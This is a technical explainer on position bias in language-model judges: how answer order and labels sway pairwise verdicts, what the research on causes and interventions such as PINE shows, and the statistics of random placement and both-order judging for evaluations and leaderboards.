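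The two mechanisms compete. For a simpler encoding, which subtracts a fixed penalty *m* for every token of distance, Wu and colleagues derive the distance at which text has the most cumulative weight:

distance ≈ number of layers ÷ (eᵐ − 1)

With *m* = 0.1, this peak lies about 300 tokens back in a network with 32 layers and about 600 tokens back in one with 64. If the verdict follows two answers of 400 tokens each, doubling the depth moves the peak from the second answer to the first. Real judges are far more complicated, but the example shows how two models of the same design could have opposite position biases.

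### Removing order from the computation

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) intervened on both mechanisms in existing models without retraining them. Their method, PINE, makes two changes in every layer. It lets the two answers attend to each other, while keeping attention causal within each answer. It also replaces the answers' original positions with new ones. When a token in one answer attends to the rest of the prompt, PINE places that token's answer last. For tokens after both answers, including the verdict, PINE places the answer with the higher attention score closer, and it computes that score without position encodings. The original order no longer affects the calculation, so the judge must give the same verdict in either order.

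The proof behind PINE shows that the order of the answers can affect the verdict only through causal attention and position encodings, because the rest of the network treats a token the same wherever it appears. This doesn't establish that these two components create the preference. A judge that had learned to favour the first answer from unbalanced training data would still need them to distinguish the first answer from the second, so PINE would remove its bias just as completely.

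The researchers tested the method on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. If there are no ties, the difference between the first two columns of the table is the net slot preference, and a positive number means a preference for the first slot.

| Judge | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second | Difference | Accuracy with PINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
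| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 36.3% | 66.2% | −29.9 | 52.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 29.5% | 76.6% | −47.1 | 58.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 61.4% | 59.6% | +1.8 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 74.2% | 74.8% | −0.6 | 74.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 79.6% | 69.5% | +10.1 | 71.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 87.2% | 75.7% | +11.5 | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 66.3% | +1.2 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.0% | 76.5% | +1.5 | 77.4% |

PINE changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 points compared with ordinary judging of shuffled pairs. The paper reports larger gains on the reasoning questions, mostly 8 to 10 points, but some of that may come from an unexpectedly low baseline. A shuffled run shows each pair in one of the two orders, so its accuracy should be close to the average of the two fixed orders. For Llama 3 8B on reasoning, the fixed orders gave 80.3% and 66.0%, an average of about 73%, but the shuffled run gave only 65.3%. PINE's 73.4%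 is 8 points above the shuffled run but almost the same as the average.

PINE changes both mechanisms at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. One of the paper's comparison methods comes closer to separating them, because it stops the second answer from attending to the first but leaves the position encodings alone. If those encodings favour nearby text, judges should now lean more towards the second slot. Llama 3 8B did, with 56.3% accuracy when the correct answer came first and 65.8% when it came second. The same change pushed Qwen 1.5 7B, a judge of similar size, towards the first slot, with 61.3% and 52.2%. Neither model was trained with attention blocked this way, so the result may partly be an artefact.

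### A preference for the label

A judge usually names its choice with a label such as "A" or "B", and it may find one label more probable before the content of the answers comes into play. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, describe this as a product of two terms:

probability of choosing a label ∝ prior preference for the label × preference for the content behind it

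If a judge's prior is 60% for the label "A" and 40% for "B", it will choose "A" unless it favours the content of the answer labelled "B" by more than 3 to 2. When the two answers are nearly equal, it will therefore choose whichever one is labelled "A".

An ordinary swap leaves the labels tied to the slots, whereas a two-by-two test varies the two independently. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, set out the four prompts this requires for a pairwise judge. Here is what two completely biased judges would choose in each:

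| Prompt | Judge that always picks the first slot | Judge that always picks "A" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X as "A", then Y as "B" | X | X |
| Y as "A", then X as "B" | Y | Y |
| X as "B", then Y as "A" | X | Y |
| Y as "B", then X as "A" | Y | X |

The ordinary swap uses only the first two prompts, where the judges behave identically. With all four, a judge that prefers only a label picks the first slot as often as the second, and a judge that prefers only a slot picks "A" as often as "B", so each preference can be measured separately.

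Zheng, Zhou and colleagues ran only part of this design. They gave 20 models multiple-choice questions and either shuffled the option labels or removed them. For GPT-3.5 on the exam benchmark MMLU, the standard deviation in success rate across the labels of the correct option was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels, and 1.0 with no labels. The bias persisted when labels no longer matched positions and mostly disappeared without labels, so they concluded that label preference was a primary cause. The bias that remained without labels was small for some models, including GPT-3.5, but still pronounced for others.

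Other researchers have questioned the evidence. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the label shuffling and found it inconclusive because its effect varied widely between models. Removing the labels also changes how the model answers, since it has to write out the chosen option or the researchers have to compare the probabilities of whole options. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that this research examined only the first token of the reply, which may behave differently from a written answer.

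Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, came closer to a two-by-two test and reached a different conclusion. They swapped the labels alone, the options together with their labels, and the options alone (the ordinary swap). Across six benchmarks, three commercial models were more sensitive to slots than to labels in 17 of 18 cases. The most revealing results come from Winogrande, a commonsense test that, like a pairwise comparison, offers two options per question. The table shows how often each model switched to the other option.

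| Model | Only labels exchanged | Options exchanged with their labels | Ordinary swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2 | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Gemini Pro | 15% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96% | 20% | 100% |

Llama 2 7B nearly always chose the same slot, whatever its label, while the 13B model nearly always chose the same label, wherever it appeared. Their accuracy was close to chance, so the content of the options had almost no effect. The ordinary swap doesn't show the difference between slot and label preference, so it makes all three Llama 2 models look the same. These are old models, but they show that even models from the same family can have position bias for different reasons.

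Both papers tested models on exam-style questions, not on judging. For judges, the clearest evidence of label preference is still the 2023 renaming test, in which changing the labels removed most of Claude-v1's preference for the first slot. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on which of the two preferences dominates.

### Where position bias runs inside a judge

A more direct approach is to switch off parts of a judge and see whether the bias shrinks. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this with 41 open-weight judges in *Opening LLM Judges*. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which compute attention separately and in parallel. Disabling the few heads that most affected position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while disabling randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. When they selected heads on one benchmark and disabled them on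 others, the bias fell by 51%, so the effect is unlikely to come from quirks of a single dataset.

A small, identifiable set of model components accounts for part of position bias, but around half of the bias remains when they are disabled. A common shortcut for finding such components is to rank them by their direct effect on the output. These rankings correlated only weakly (0.31) with the effects of disabling the components, because most of the influence on the verdict passed indirectly through later parts of the network.

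*One Bias After Another* (2026) found something similar in reward models, which score answers for use in training. Removing internal signals that represented position reduced the bias in many cases without eliminating it. One model strongly favoured the last option and all the others the first. Experiments like these can locate a bias inside a trained model, but they don't explain why training produced heads or signals that favour one slot over the other.

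### Does an order flip mean that the judge was guessing?

Many evaluators count it as a tie when a judge's verdict changes after the two answers swap places. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) gives the usual justification, that the change indicates the judge can't confidently tell which answer is better. On this view, the judge has no real preference between the answers, so their position or labels determine its choice.

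Some evidence suggests that a model relies on position when it is unsure which answer is better. Flips, where the model changes its choice after the answers are reordered, are most common when the answers are close in quality. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, Wei and colleagues found that the larger models flipped more in subjects where they were less accurate.

*Tampered ML*, by Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), is the strongest evidence against it. Each of its 1,858 pairs contains an experiment proposal based on a published machine learning paper and a copy with one methodological flaw added. The median proposal is about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes only 2% of the text. Judges see each pair in both orders and have to pick the sounder design each time. The best judges, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were right in both orders on 78% to 79% of pairs and in only one order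 on about one pair in six.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much less consistent. It was right in both orders on 43% of pairs, right in one on 47%, and wrong in both on about 10%. If it had guessed at random whenever it couldn't judge a pair, it would have been wrong in both orders on about 23% of pairs, half the share it got right in one order. So it wasn't guessing at random. But a judge that always picks the same position when it can't judge a pair would also rarely be wrong in both orders, and these counts can't rule that out.

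The researchers therefore took all 8,781 cases in which one of 19 judges was right in only one of the two orders, and gave Claude Opus 4.7 the judge's reasoning from the order it got right, along with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning had identified the changed element, the change and why it was a problem. This rate ranged from 73.5% for MiniMax M2.5 to 92.6% for Opus 4.7, which was assessing its own reasoning. In another 14.4% of cases, the reasoning had criticised the right element for a different reason. Only eight cases contained no valid criticism. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rechecked 160 cases. GPT-5.2 agreed with Opus 4.7 on more than 90% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient and would have raised the rates.

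These judges clearly had relevant knowledge, which rules out the simplest form of guessing, but that knowledge may not have decided their verdicts. The two proposals are almost identical, so a judge that already leans towards the first and looks for a reason to reject the second will quickly find the edited passage. Because that passage is flawed, the judge's reason will often be correct. The audit covered only the order in which the judge was right, so it can't show how often the judge noticed the same flaw in the other order and excused it. This happened in at least some cases. One judge called the exclusion of failed runs a red flag in one order and praised it in the other.

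Order also affected judges when it didn't change their verdict. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several judges reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound proposal came second. The pattern was strongest in Claude Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that reading the flawed proposal first may distort the assessment of the sound one. That would fit with causal attention, which processes the second answer in light of the first.

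Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human verdict from a judge's internal activity. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is made to look attractive, 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time on average, even with both orders combined. The probe reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The judges' activity therefore contained useful information that their verdicts did not reflect, although the experiment doesn't show that the judges used it. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, the probe did no better than the combined verdicts, and both were only slightly above 50%, so the judges may have had little information about which answer was better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that activity before the verdict can predict whether swapping the answers will change it,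 but did not show that this activity causes the change.

A verdict can therefore flip because the judge detects no difference between the answers, or because it detects a flaw but weighs it differently depending on the order. The first cause is more likely for near-identical chatbot answers and the second for *Tampered ML*. The verdicts alone don't show which cause applies, so counting every flip as a tie treats some detected flaws as undetected.

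### Why the direction is hard to predict

A judge's depth does not consistently predict which slot it favours. In the Qwen 1.5 results, the two smallest judges favoured the second slot and the two largest favoured the first, but in *PRIMEAPE* the small Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured the first. A judge's preference in one study also does not carry over to the next. The judges in *Tampered ML* usually favoured the first slot, even though they included Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had all favoured the second slot in the tests by Zhang and colleagues or Ai and colleagues.

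Architecture alone can't explain why GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.0 Pro favored different positions on different tasks, because a model's attention mask and position encodings stay the same. The prompt, the labels, the length of the answers and the kind of question all change, and any of these could alter the balance between competing influences. Training data isn't a simple explanation either. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues expected models trained on the same data to share a preference, since some options may be correct more often in that data, but found no consistent pattern within model families. They suspect an interaction between the data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings.

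A better test would run one judge on several tasks with all four combinations of label and slot, then repeat the runs, altering causal attention and position encodings separately. These changes require the model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for the Claude, GPT and Gemini judges that many evaluations use. For those judges, the practical way to learn the direction of the bias is to measure it on the task at hand.

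## How does random placement cancel position bias in an evaluation?

Random placement puts each system's answers in the first slot about half the time, so the slot the judge favours helps both systems about equally often. The average over many verdicts then indicates which system's answers the judge prefers, even if the evaluator doesn't know which slot the judge favours or why. The verdict on any single pair still depends on the order in which the judge saw the answers.

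### A model with two numbers

Suppose a judge compares candidates X and Y. Let *d* be its preference for X's content and *b* its preference for the first slot. Both are log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance that the judge picks X divided by the chance that it picks Y. The log-odds that the judge picks X are:

with X first: *d* + *b*

with X second: *d* − *b*

The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts log-odds *z* to a probability. Suppose a judge favors answer X over answer Y by *d* = 0.4 in log-odds and favors whichever answer comes first by *b* = 1. Without the slot preference, the judge would pick X 59.9% of the time. With it, the judge picks X 80.2% of the time when X is first and 35.4% when X is second. An evaluator who always puts X second would conclude that Y is better. Random placement puts X in each slot equally often on average, so the judge would pick X 57.8%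 of the time, and the evaluator would correctly conclude that X is better.

The same holds for other values. If *d* = 0, the two probabilities are σ(*b*) and σ(−*b*), which always add up to 1, so their mean is exactly 50% however strong the slot preference. Raising *d* above zero raises both probabilities and lifts the mean above 50%, and lowering *d* below zero does the opposite. The mean is therefore above 50% for whichever candidate's content the judge prefers. That candidate may not be better, because averaging over orders doesn't correct other biases, such as overrating long answers.

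This model resembles the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each competitor a strength and treats *d* as the difference between two strengths. Davidson and Beaver extended that model in 1977 to allow for the order within a pair. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model of the same form to judges of news summaries, with *d* = 2θ and *b* = 2β. The *b* of 1 in the example is about as strong as the preference they estimated for GPT-4o-mini, but in the other direction. With their value for Claude Haiku 4.5 (*b* = −4.7) and the same *d*, the judge would still favour X on average, but only 50.4% of the time, because a strong slot preference also shrinks the margin.

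If each slot always has the same label, *b* also includes any preference the judge has for a label such as "A", and random placement cancels that preference along with the position bias.

### Coin flips, exact balance and both-order judging

An evaluator can flip a coin for each pair to decide whether X goes first. Another option is exact balance, in which X goes first in a randomly chosen half of the pairs. The third is both-order judging. All three methods give the same win rate on average, and this doesn't depend on the log-odds model. For a given pair, let *p*₁ be the probability that X wins when it is first and *p*₂ the probability that it wins when it is second. Then define:

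*m* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ 2

*h* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ 2

In the example, *m* is 0.578 and *h* is 0.224. A coin flip gives X a win probability of *p*₁ half the time and *p*₂ the other half, so its overall win probability is *m*. The other two methods also give an average of *m*.

They differ in how much the result varies by chance. If the evaluator flips one coin for the whole run, X's win rate with Judge P from the worked example would be either 75% or 45%. These results would average 60% over many runs, but each run would miss that average by 15 percentage points.

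Separate flips for each pair solve this problem when there are enough pairs. With 10 pairs, the split between the two orders is 7 to 3 or more uneven about a third of the time, and a 7 to 3 split moves X's expected win rate under Judge P by 6 points. With 100 pairs, a typical imbalance is 55 to 45, which moves the expected win rate by only 1.5 points.

Now suppose the judge sees the same pair twice. The evaluator can flip a coin before each call or use each order once. The variance of X's average result is:

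two random-order calls: *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ 2

one call in each order: [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ 4 = [*m*(1 − *m*) − *h*²] ÷ 2

The last step substitutes *p*₁ = *m* + *h* and *p*₂ = *m* − *h*. Using each order once therefore lowers the variance by *h*²/2. In the example, it falls from 0.122 to 0.097, or by about a fifth. Using each order once does better because two coin flips produce the same order half the time, and then the slot preference doesn't cancel.

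### Should the second call go to a new pair?

Most evaluators care about a system's win rate over many questions, not about one pair. They could use the second call on a different question instead. The comparison then also depends on how much *m* varies from question to question. If the evaluator draws questions at random, the variance of the estimated win rate is:

both orders on one pair: [mean of *m*(1 − *m*) − mean of *h*²] ÷ 2 + variance of *m*

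one random-order call on each of two pairs: [mean of *m*(1 − *m*) + variance of *m*] ÷ 2

For the second line, let μ be the mean of *m* over all questions. A random-order call on a random question is a win with probability μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). This equals the mean of *m*(1 − *m*) plus the variance of *m*, and averaging two such calls halves it. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

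difference = [variance of *m* − mean of *h*²] ÷ 2

Judging one pair in both orders is better only when the mean of *h*² exceeds the variance of *m* across pairs, meaning that order affects the verdicts more than the choice of question does.

Assume that two systems are evenly matched and that the judge always repeats its verdict on an identical prompt. Judging one pair in both orders is then better than judging two pairs once each only if swapping the order flips the verdict on more than half of all pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was well above that level on news summaries, but most recent judges are below it. An evaluator with more questions available therefore usually gets a more precise win rate by judging twice as many of them once each, in random order.

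The following table applies this to Judges P and Q, which both give X a true average win rate of 60%. It assumes 100 calls, with questions drawn from a large population.

| Use of 100 calls | Judge P: expected win rate | Judge P: standard error | Judge Q: expected win rate | Judge Q: standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X always first, 100 pairs | 75% | 4.3 points | 60% | 4.9 points |
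| Coin flip for each of 100 pairs | 60% | 4.9 points | 60% | 4.9 points |
| Exactly 50 of 100 pairs with X first | 60% | 4.7 points | 60% | 4.9 points |
| Both orders on 50 pairs | 60% | 5.3 points | 60% | 5.3 points |

Under Judge P, the fixed order has the smallest standard error, but its estimate is wrong by 15 points. A small standard error does not mean the estimate is accurate, because it reflects only chance variation and not the bias that all the verdicts share.

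Exact balance helps a little with Judge P and not at all with Judge Q. With *n* pairs, it lowers the variance by the square of the mean of *h*, divided by *n*. The mean of *h* is half the net slot preference, so flips in opposite directions cancel and don't add to the reduction. For evenly matched systems, exact balance would reduce the variance by about 2% at a net slot preference of 0.14, the average in *PRIMEAPE*, and by 23% at 0.48, the strongest there. A coin flip is therefore nearly as good for most judges. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found much the same for the order of score options in a rubric.

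These calculations count only judge calls. A new question also requires a new answer from each system, which may cost more than the verdict. Many benchmarks have a fixed set of questions, so there may be no new ones to add. If Judge P judged a fixed set of 100 pairs once each, the coin flips alone would make X's win rate vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Judging every pair in both orders would remove that variation but would take 100 more calls.

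The derivations assume several kinds of independence. Given a pair and an order, the verdict on one call must not influence the verdict on another. The coin flips must be independent of each other and of the answers. The comparison between one pair and two also requires the questions to be independent draws from the population the evaluator wants to learn about. A cache that returns a stored verdict breaks the first assumption, and a benchmark with several versions of the same question breaks the last. If a tie counts as half a win, the expressions for the individual variances change, but the *h*²/2 saving and the condition for judging one pair twice stay the same.

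### What a single order leaves out

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured how much the order of the answers contributes to the variation in a judge's verdicts. They tested every combination of several prompt versions and both orders, and repeated each one. This let them split the disagreement between verdicts on the same pair into four parts: the effect of the prompt's wording or layout, the effect of order, the extent to which the order effect changes with the prompt (the interaction), and random variation between identical calls.

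One of their comparisons used 50 pairs from LLMBar, six layouts of the same prompt and four repeats. The second column below shows the chance that two verdicts on the same pair disagree when layout and order are chosen at random for each verdict. The other columns split that disagreement by source.

| Judge | Chance of disagreement | Due to order | Due to repeated calls | Due to layout and interaction |
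| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.0% | 19% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.5% | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16.0% | 69% | 9% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 10% | 89% | 1% |

If there are no ties, the order part equals 2*h*². For Gemma-3-27B this implies a mean *h*² of roughly 0.055, close to the 0.050 in the example with *d* = 0.4 and *b* = 1.

If an evaluator had tested Gemma-3-27B in only one order, the data would be missing the largest source of its disagreement, and the judge would look very stable. The definitions in the decomposition also imply that, within a single order, the variation between prompts mixes the prompt part with the interaction. An evaluator who rewords the prompt and gets a different verdict therefore can't tell whether the new wording changed how the judge assessed the answers or only its slot preference.

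Setting the temperature to zero can make position bias worse. Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0 for Qwen3.6-27B on 40 pairs, with 48 wordings. Variation between identical calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006 on their scale, but variation due to answer order more than tripled, from 0.055 to 0.178. For a second judge, Gemma4-31B, variation due to answer order barely changed (0.058 to 0.063).

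The two-number model may explain Qwen's result. For a judge that answers with a single token, the temperature divides the log-odds. At a temperature of 0.2, a *d* of 0.4 and a *b* of 1 become 2 and 5. X's win probability then rises from 80.2% to 99.9% in the first slot and falls from 35.4% to 4.7% in the second. At a temperature of zero, the judge would always pick the first slot, so the two orders would produce a tie.

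Examples in the prompt had a similar side effect. Giving Qwen3.6-27B three worked examples instead of a plain instruction made its verdicts depend less on the exact wording, but raised the part due to order from 0.098 to 0.167. An evaluator who improves a prompt by testing it with the answers in only one order could therefore increase position bias without noticing.

Feng and colleagues also compared two balanced ways of using four calls on a pair. One uses two prompt wordings, each in both orders, and the other uses four wordings, with two in each order. The average order effect cancels either way. Four wordings give a more precise average when the prompt part is larger than the interaction. In practice the choice made little difference, since accuracy differed by at most 1.77 points across ten settings.

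### The effect on a leaderboard

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) examines how judging each pair of answers in a single order affects model ratings. Eight judges each saw about 25,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and scored the answers of 55 models on six criteria. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a rescaled version of the Bradley–Terry strengths, and compared them with ratings based on the site's human votes. A gap of 100 Elo points means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time.

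When the two orders were examined separately, three judges preferred the first answer 61% to 66% of the time, even though the prompt told them not to let position influence their scores. Appearing first was worth about half a point on a ten-point scale. Among verdicts that named a winner, 30% to 36% flipped when the answers were swapped.

The effect on the ratings looks small by one measure and large by another. The average error against the human ratings differed by only about 3 points between the two orders, and even with both orders combined it was between 28 and 63 points for the eight judges. But the ratings of some frontier models moved by 100 points or more when the researchers used a single order. The average error can miss these shifts because one model's rating may move closer to its human rating while another's moves away. A 100-point shift matters far more than the average error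 to a developer who wants to know where one new model stands.

Some recent work still uses a fixed order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judge-based leaderboards vary, always put the reference answer first and the candidate second in its main comparisons. The paper acknowledges that a slot preference would not average out in this design and could shift the win rates. In the two-number model with *b* = 1, a candidate exactly as good as the reference would win only 26.9% of the time.

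A leaderboard with this design could still rank the candidates correctly if *b* is the same for all of them, because the fixed order then lowers each candidate's log-odds by the same amount. But slot preferences vary with the material, which can change the ranking. For example, if one candidate has *d* = 0.4 and *b* = 1.2 and another has *d* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, the better candidate wins 31.0% of the time in the second slot and the weaker one wins 37.8%.

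The study's swap test compared Flash and Flash-Lite, two models of clearly different strength. The paper notes that a consistent difference in quality could hide a slot preference in such a test, and suggests swapping a few nearly tied pairs, which would take far fewer comparisons than doubling the whole benchmark.

Evaluators can also try to correct for order afterwards by adding a term like *b* to the rating model. But verdicts from one order give only the sum *d* + *b*, so separating the two terms requires other information. *DIAL* (2026) combines the verdicts of several judges with a small set of human preferences and fits a separate order term for each judge. Its tests kept all the verdicts from one order but only 5% of the swapped ones, and added artificial judges that picked the first slot 90% of the time regardless of content. The method stayed stable, while methods that ignored order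 deteriorated. This helps with unbalanced data that already exist, but random placement is safer for a new evaluation because it works even if the slot preference changes from pair to pair.

### What major benchmarks do

The benchmarks MT-bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare a new model with a fixed reference, and all three vary which answer comes first.

For MT-bench, Zheng and colleagues judged each pair in both orders, counting a win only if the same answer won twice and a tie otherwise. They described random placement as a more aggressive alternative that can work at large scale. AlpacaEval uses random placement by default, so each pair needs only one call. Kargi and Salinas report that Arena-Hard judges both orders and averages the scores. They do the same, except that they record a tie if the preferred answer changes with the order.

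Random placement is enough for estimating an overall win rate on a large set of questions. An evaluator who needs a verdict on each pair, for instance to select examples for people to review, has to run the judge in both orders, because a single call in random order doesn't show whether the verdict would change if the answers were swapped.

### Putting random placement into practice

Random placement takes only a few lines of code, but errors are easy to miss because the results still look plausible. The program should choose the order of the answers at random, separately for every call. If it derives the random seed from the question, for example, repeated calls on a question will all use the same order, and repeating them won't reduce the effect of position.

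The program then has to map each verdict back to the candidate. A judge that answers "A" has chosen whichever candidate was labelled "A" on that call. If the program randomises the order but always credits "A" to X, it measures how often the judge picks the first slot. With *d* = 0.4 and *b* = 1, it would report a win rate of 72.4% for X, and the same rate for Y if someone swapped the two systems' names in the input.

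Failed calls can disturb the balance between the two orders. If a judge returns unusable answers more often in one order, dropping them leaves more verdicts from the other. This can be a serious problem, as Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no valid verdict on 82% of calls in one test by Feng and colleagues. They kept invalid answers as a separate outcome and repeated a call, in its original order, only if a technical fault had prevented any answer. Drawing a new order for a repeated call would favour the order in which calls fail less often.

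The program should also record the order of the answers in every call, so that the evaluator can compare X's win rate when it stood first with its win rate when it stood second. The gap between the two rates estimates the net slot preference without any extra calls to the judge, and its standard error is about 4.5 points for 500 pairs. The gap would be an obvious 30 points for Judge P and zero for Judge Q.

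To find flips like Judge Q's, the evaluator has to run the judge on at least a sample of pairs in both orders. With a random sample of 100 pairs, the evaluator can estimate the flip rate to within about 10 percentage points without labeling the correct answers. Kargi and Salinas recommend such a check before relying on a judge's ratings. One of their judges, Qwen3-32B, reversed its preference on 46.8% of pairs in a set of French comparisons when the order was swapped. They advise using a better-validated judge in such cases.

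## What errors remain after both orders are averaged?

Averaging the two orders cancels a constant slot preference, but the result still differs from what an unbiased judge would report. Margins are too small, individual verdicts remain unreliable, and the score depends on how the evaluator counts verdicts that change with the order. The average can also be biased if some candidates gain more than others from the favoured slot, or if verdicts go missing more often in one order. When a judge rates many items in one prompt, shuffling them and averaging the ratings can even make the worse group of items score higher.

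### Margins shrink

Suppose again that a judge favours X's content by *d* = 0.4 in log-odds and the first slot by *b*. The last column of the table converts X's average win rate into a lead in Elo points.

| *b* | X wins when first | X wins when second | Average | Apparent lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 69 points |
| 1 | 80.2% | 35.4% | 57.8% | 55 points |
| 2 | 91.7% | 16.8% | 54.2% | 30 points |

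The judge's preference for X's content is the same in every row. But a win rate can't exceed 100%, so X gains less from being placed first than it loses from being placed second. At *b* = 2, it gains 32 percentage points when first and loses 43 when second.

A smaller margin takes more pairs to detect. An evaluator who judges each pair once, in random order, needs more than five times as many pairs at *b* = 2 as at *b* = 0 to establish X's lead with the same confidence.

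Shrinkage can also change a ranking. Suppose one system beats a reference by *d* = 0.4 and another by *d* = 0.3. If *b* is 2 in the first comparison and 0 in the second, the average win rates are 54.2% and 57.4%, so the weaker system looks better. Averaging preserves the ranking as long as *b* is the same in both comparisons.

The shrinkage comes from averaging probabilities rather than log-odds. In the row with *b* = 1, X's log-odds are 1.4 when it is first and −0.6 when it is second, and their average is exactly 0.4. But log-odds can't be read from a single verdict, so an evaluator has to estimate them from many swapped pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did.

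An evaluator can also read the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply. This takes little compute but can badly distort the estimate of *b*. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied 924 pairs on which the judge would not have started its reply with a verdict. Forcing a verdict from the first token produced flips on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write its reply first. The judge's accuracy hardly changed in most conditions, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

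On a real leaderboard, other errors can outweigh the shrinkage. Kargi and Salinas averaged both orders and still found that their eight judges spread models too far apart, rating weak models lower and strong models higher than human votes did. They attribute this mainly to converting the judge's scores into wins and losses, which makes a narrow lead count as much as a decisive one. Converting the score differences into win probabilities instead reduced the average error to 17.9 Elo points. Even before this correction, the models were mostly in the right order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human leaderboard.

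### Individual verdicts stay unreliable

If Judge P judges each question once, with the answers in random order, chance decides the verdict on the 40 questions where its verdict depends on the order. A second run with new random orders would reverse about 20 of those verdicts, although the expected win rate is 60% in both runs. Judging both orders identifies the 40 questions but doesn't show which answer is better on any of them.

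The combined verdict from both orders can still change when the evaluator repeats the procedure. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The judge saw each pair in both orders and gave one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Three identical runs at temperature zero gave GPT-4.1 mini overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. On average, however, the outcome for 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie from one run to another.

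The changes largely cancelled in the overall score. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched winner. Prompts on which the two orders had averaged to an exact tie were the least stable, and 43.4% of them changed on a rerun. Of the prompts with the two largest margins, only 4% to 6% changed.

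This instability comes from random variation between identical calls, but position bias could make it worse. If a judge slightly favours whichever answer comes first, its verdicts in the two orders cancel to a tie, and a small change in either verdict is enough to break the tie. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, so the rate would probably be lower for models whose scores differ more.

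A judge with little average bias can still make unstable individual choices. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared rankings from one fixed order of a rubric's score options against rankings averaged over balanced orders. The top-ranked answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, and on 21% to 38% for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least average bias. This instability matters most when a developer uses each verdict as a training label or reward.

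### Counting flips and ties

An evaluator who judges both orders has to decide how to score a flip. If each of Judge P's 40 flips counts as half a win, X scores 60%. If the flips are dropped, X wins 40 of the remaining 60 questions, or 66.7%. Some papers also report consistent wins as a share of all questions, which here is 40%.

The next table keeps X's consistent wins at twice Y's and changes only the number of flips.

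| Flips | Consistent wins, X / Y | Flips count as half a win | Flips dropped | Consistent wins as share of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60 / 30 | 65% | 66.7% | 60% |
| 40 | 40 / 20 | 60% | 66.7% | 40% |
| 70 | 20 / 10 | 55% | 66.7% | 20% |

Counting each flip as half a win pulls the score closer to 50% the more flips there are. Dropping flips hides how often the judge flipped and leaves mainly the pairs that were easier to separate, because most flips occur between answers of similar quality, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) confirms.

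The choice of scoring rule can change which method looks best, as the results in *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) show. The paper tests ways of selecting customer reviews for a language model to summarise, with the aim of representing the full spread of opinion. Five judges compared the resulting summaries with those from an ordinary search, in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order became a tie. With five reviews per summary, the judges had very different tie rates:

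| Judge | Ties |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 79% |

Thakur and colleagues interpret a higher tie rate as stronger position bias. But the prompt also let the judges call a tie outright, so the tie totals include both verdicts that flipped when the order changed and pairs that a judge considered equal in both orders. Nova Pro may call more outright ties than Claude. When two judges both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one, so most of their disagreement was about whether there was a winner.

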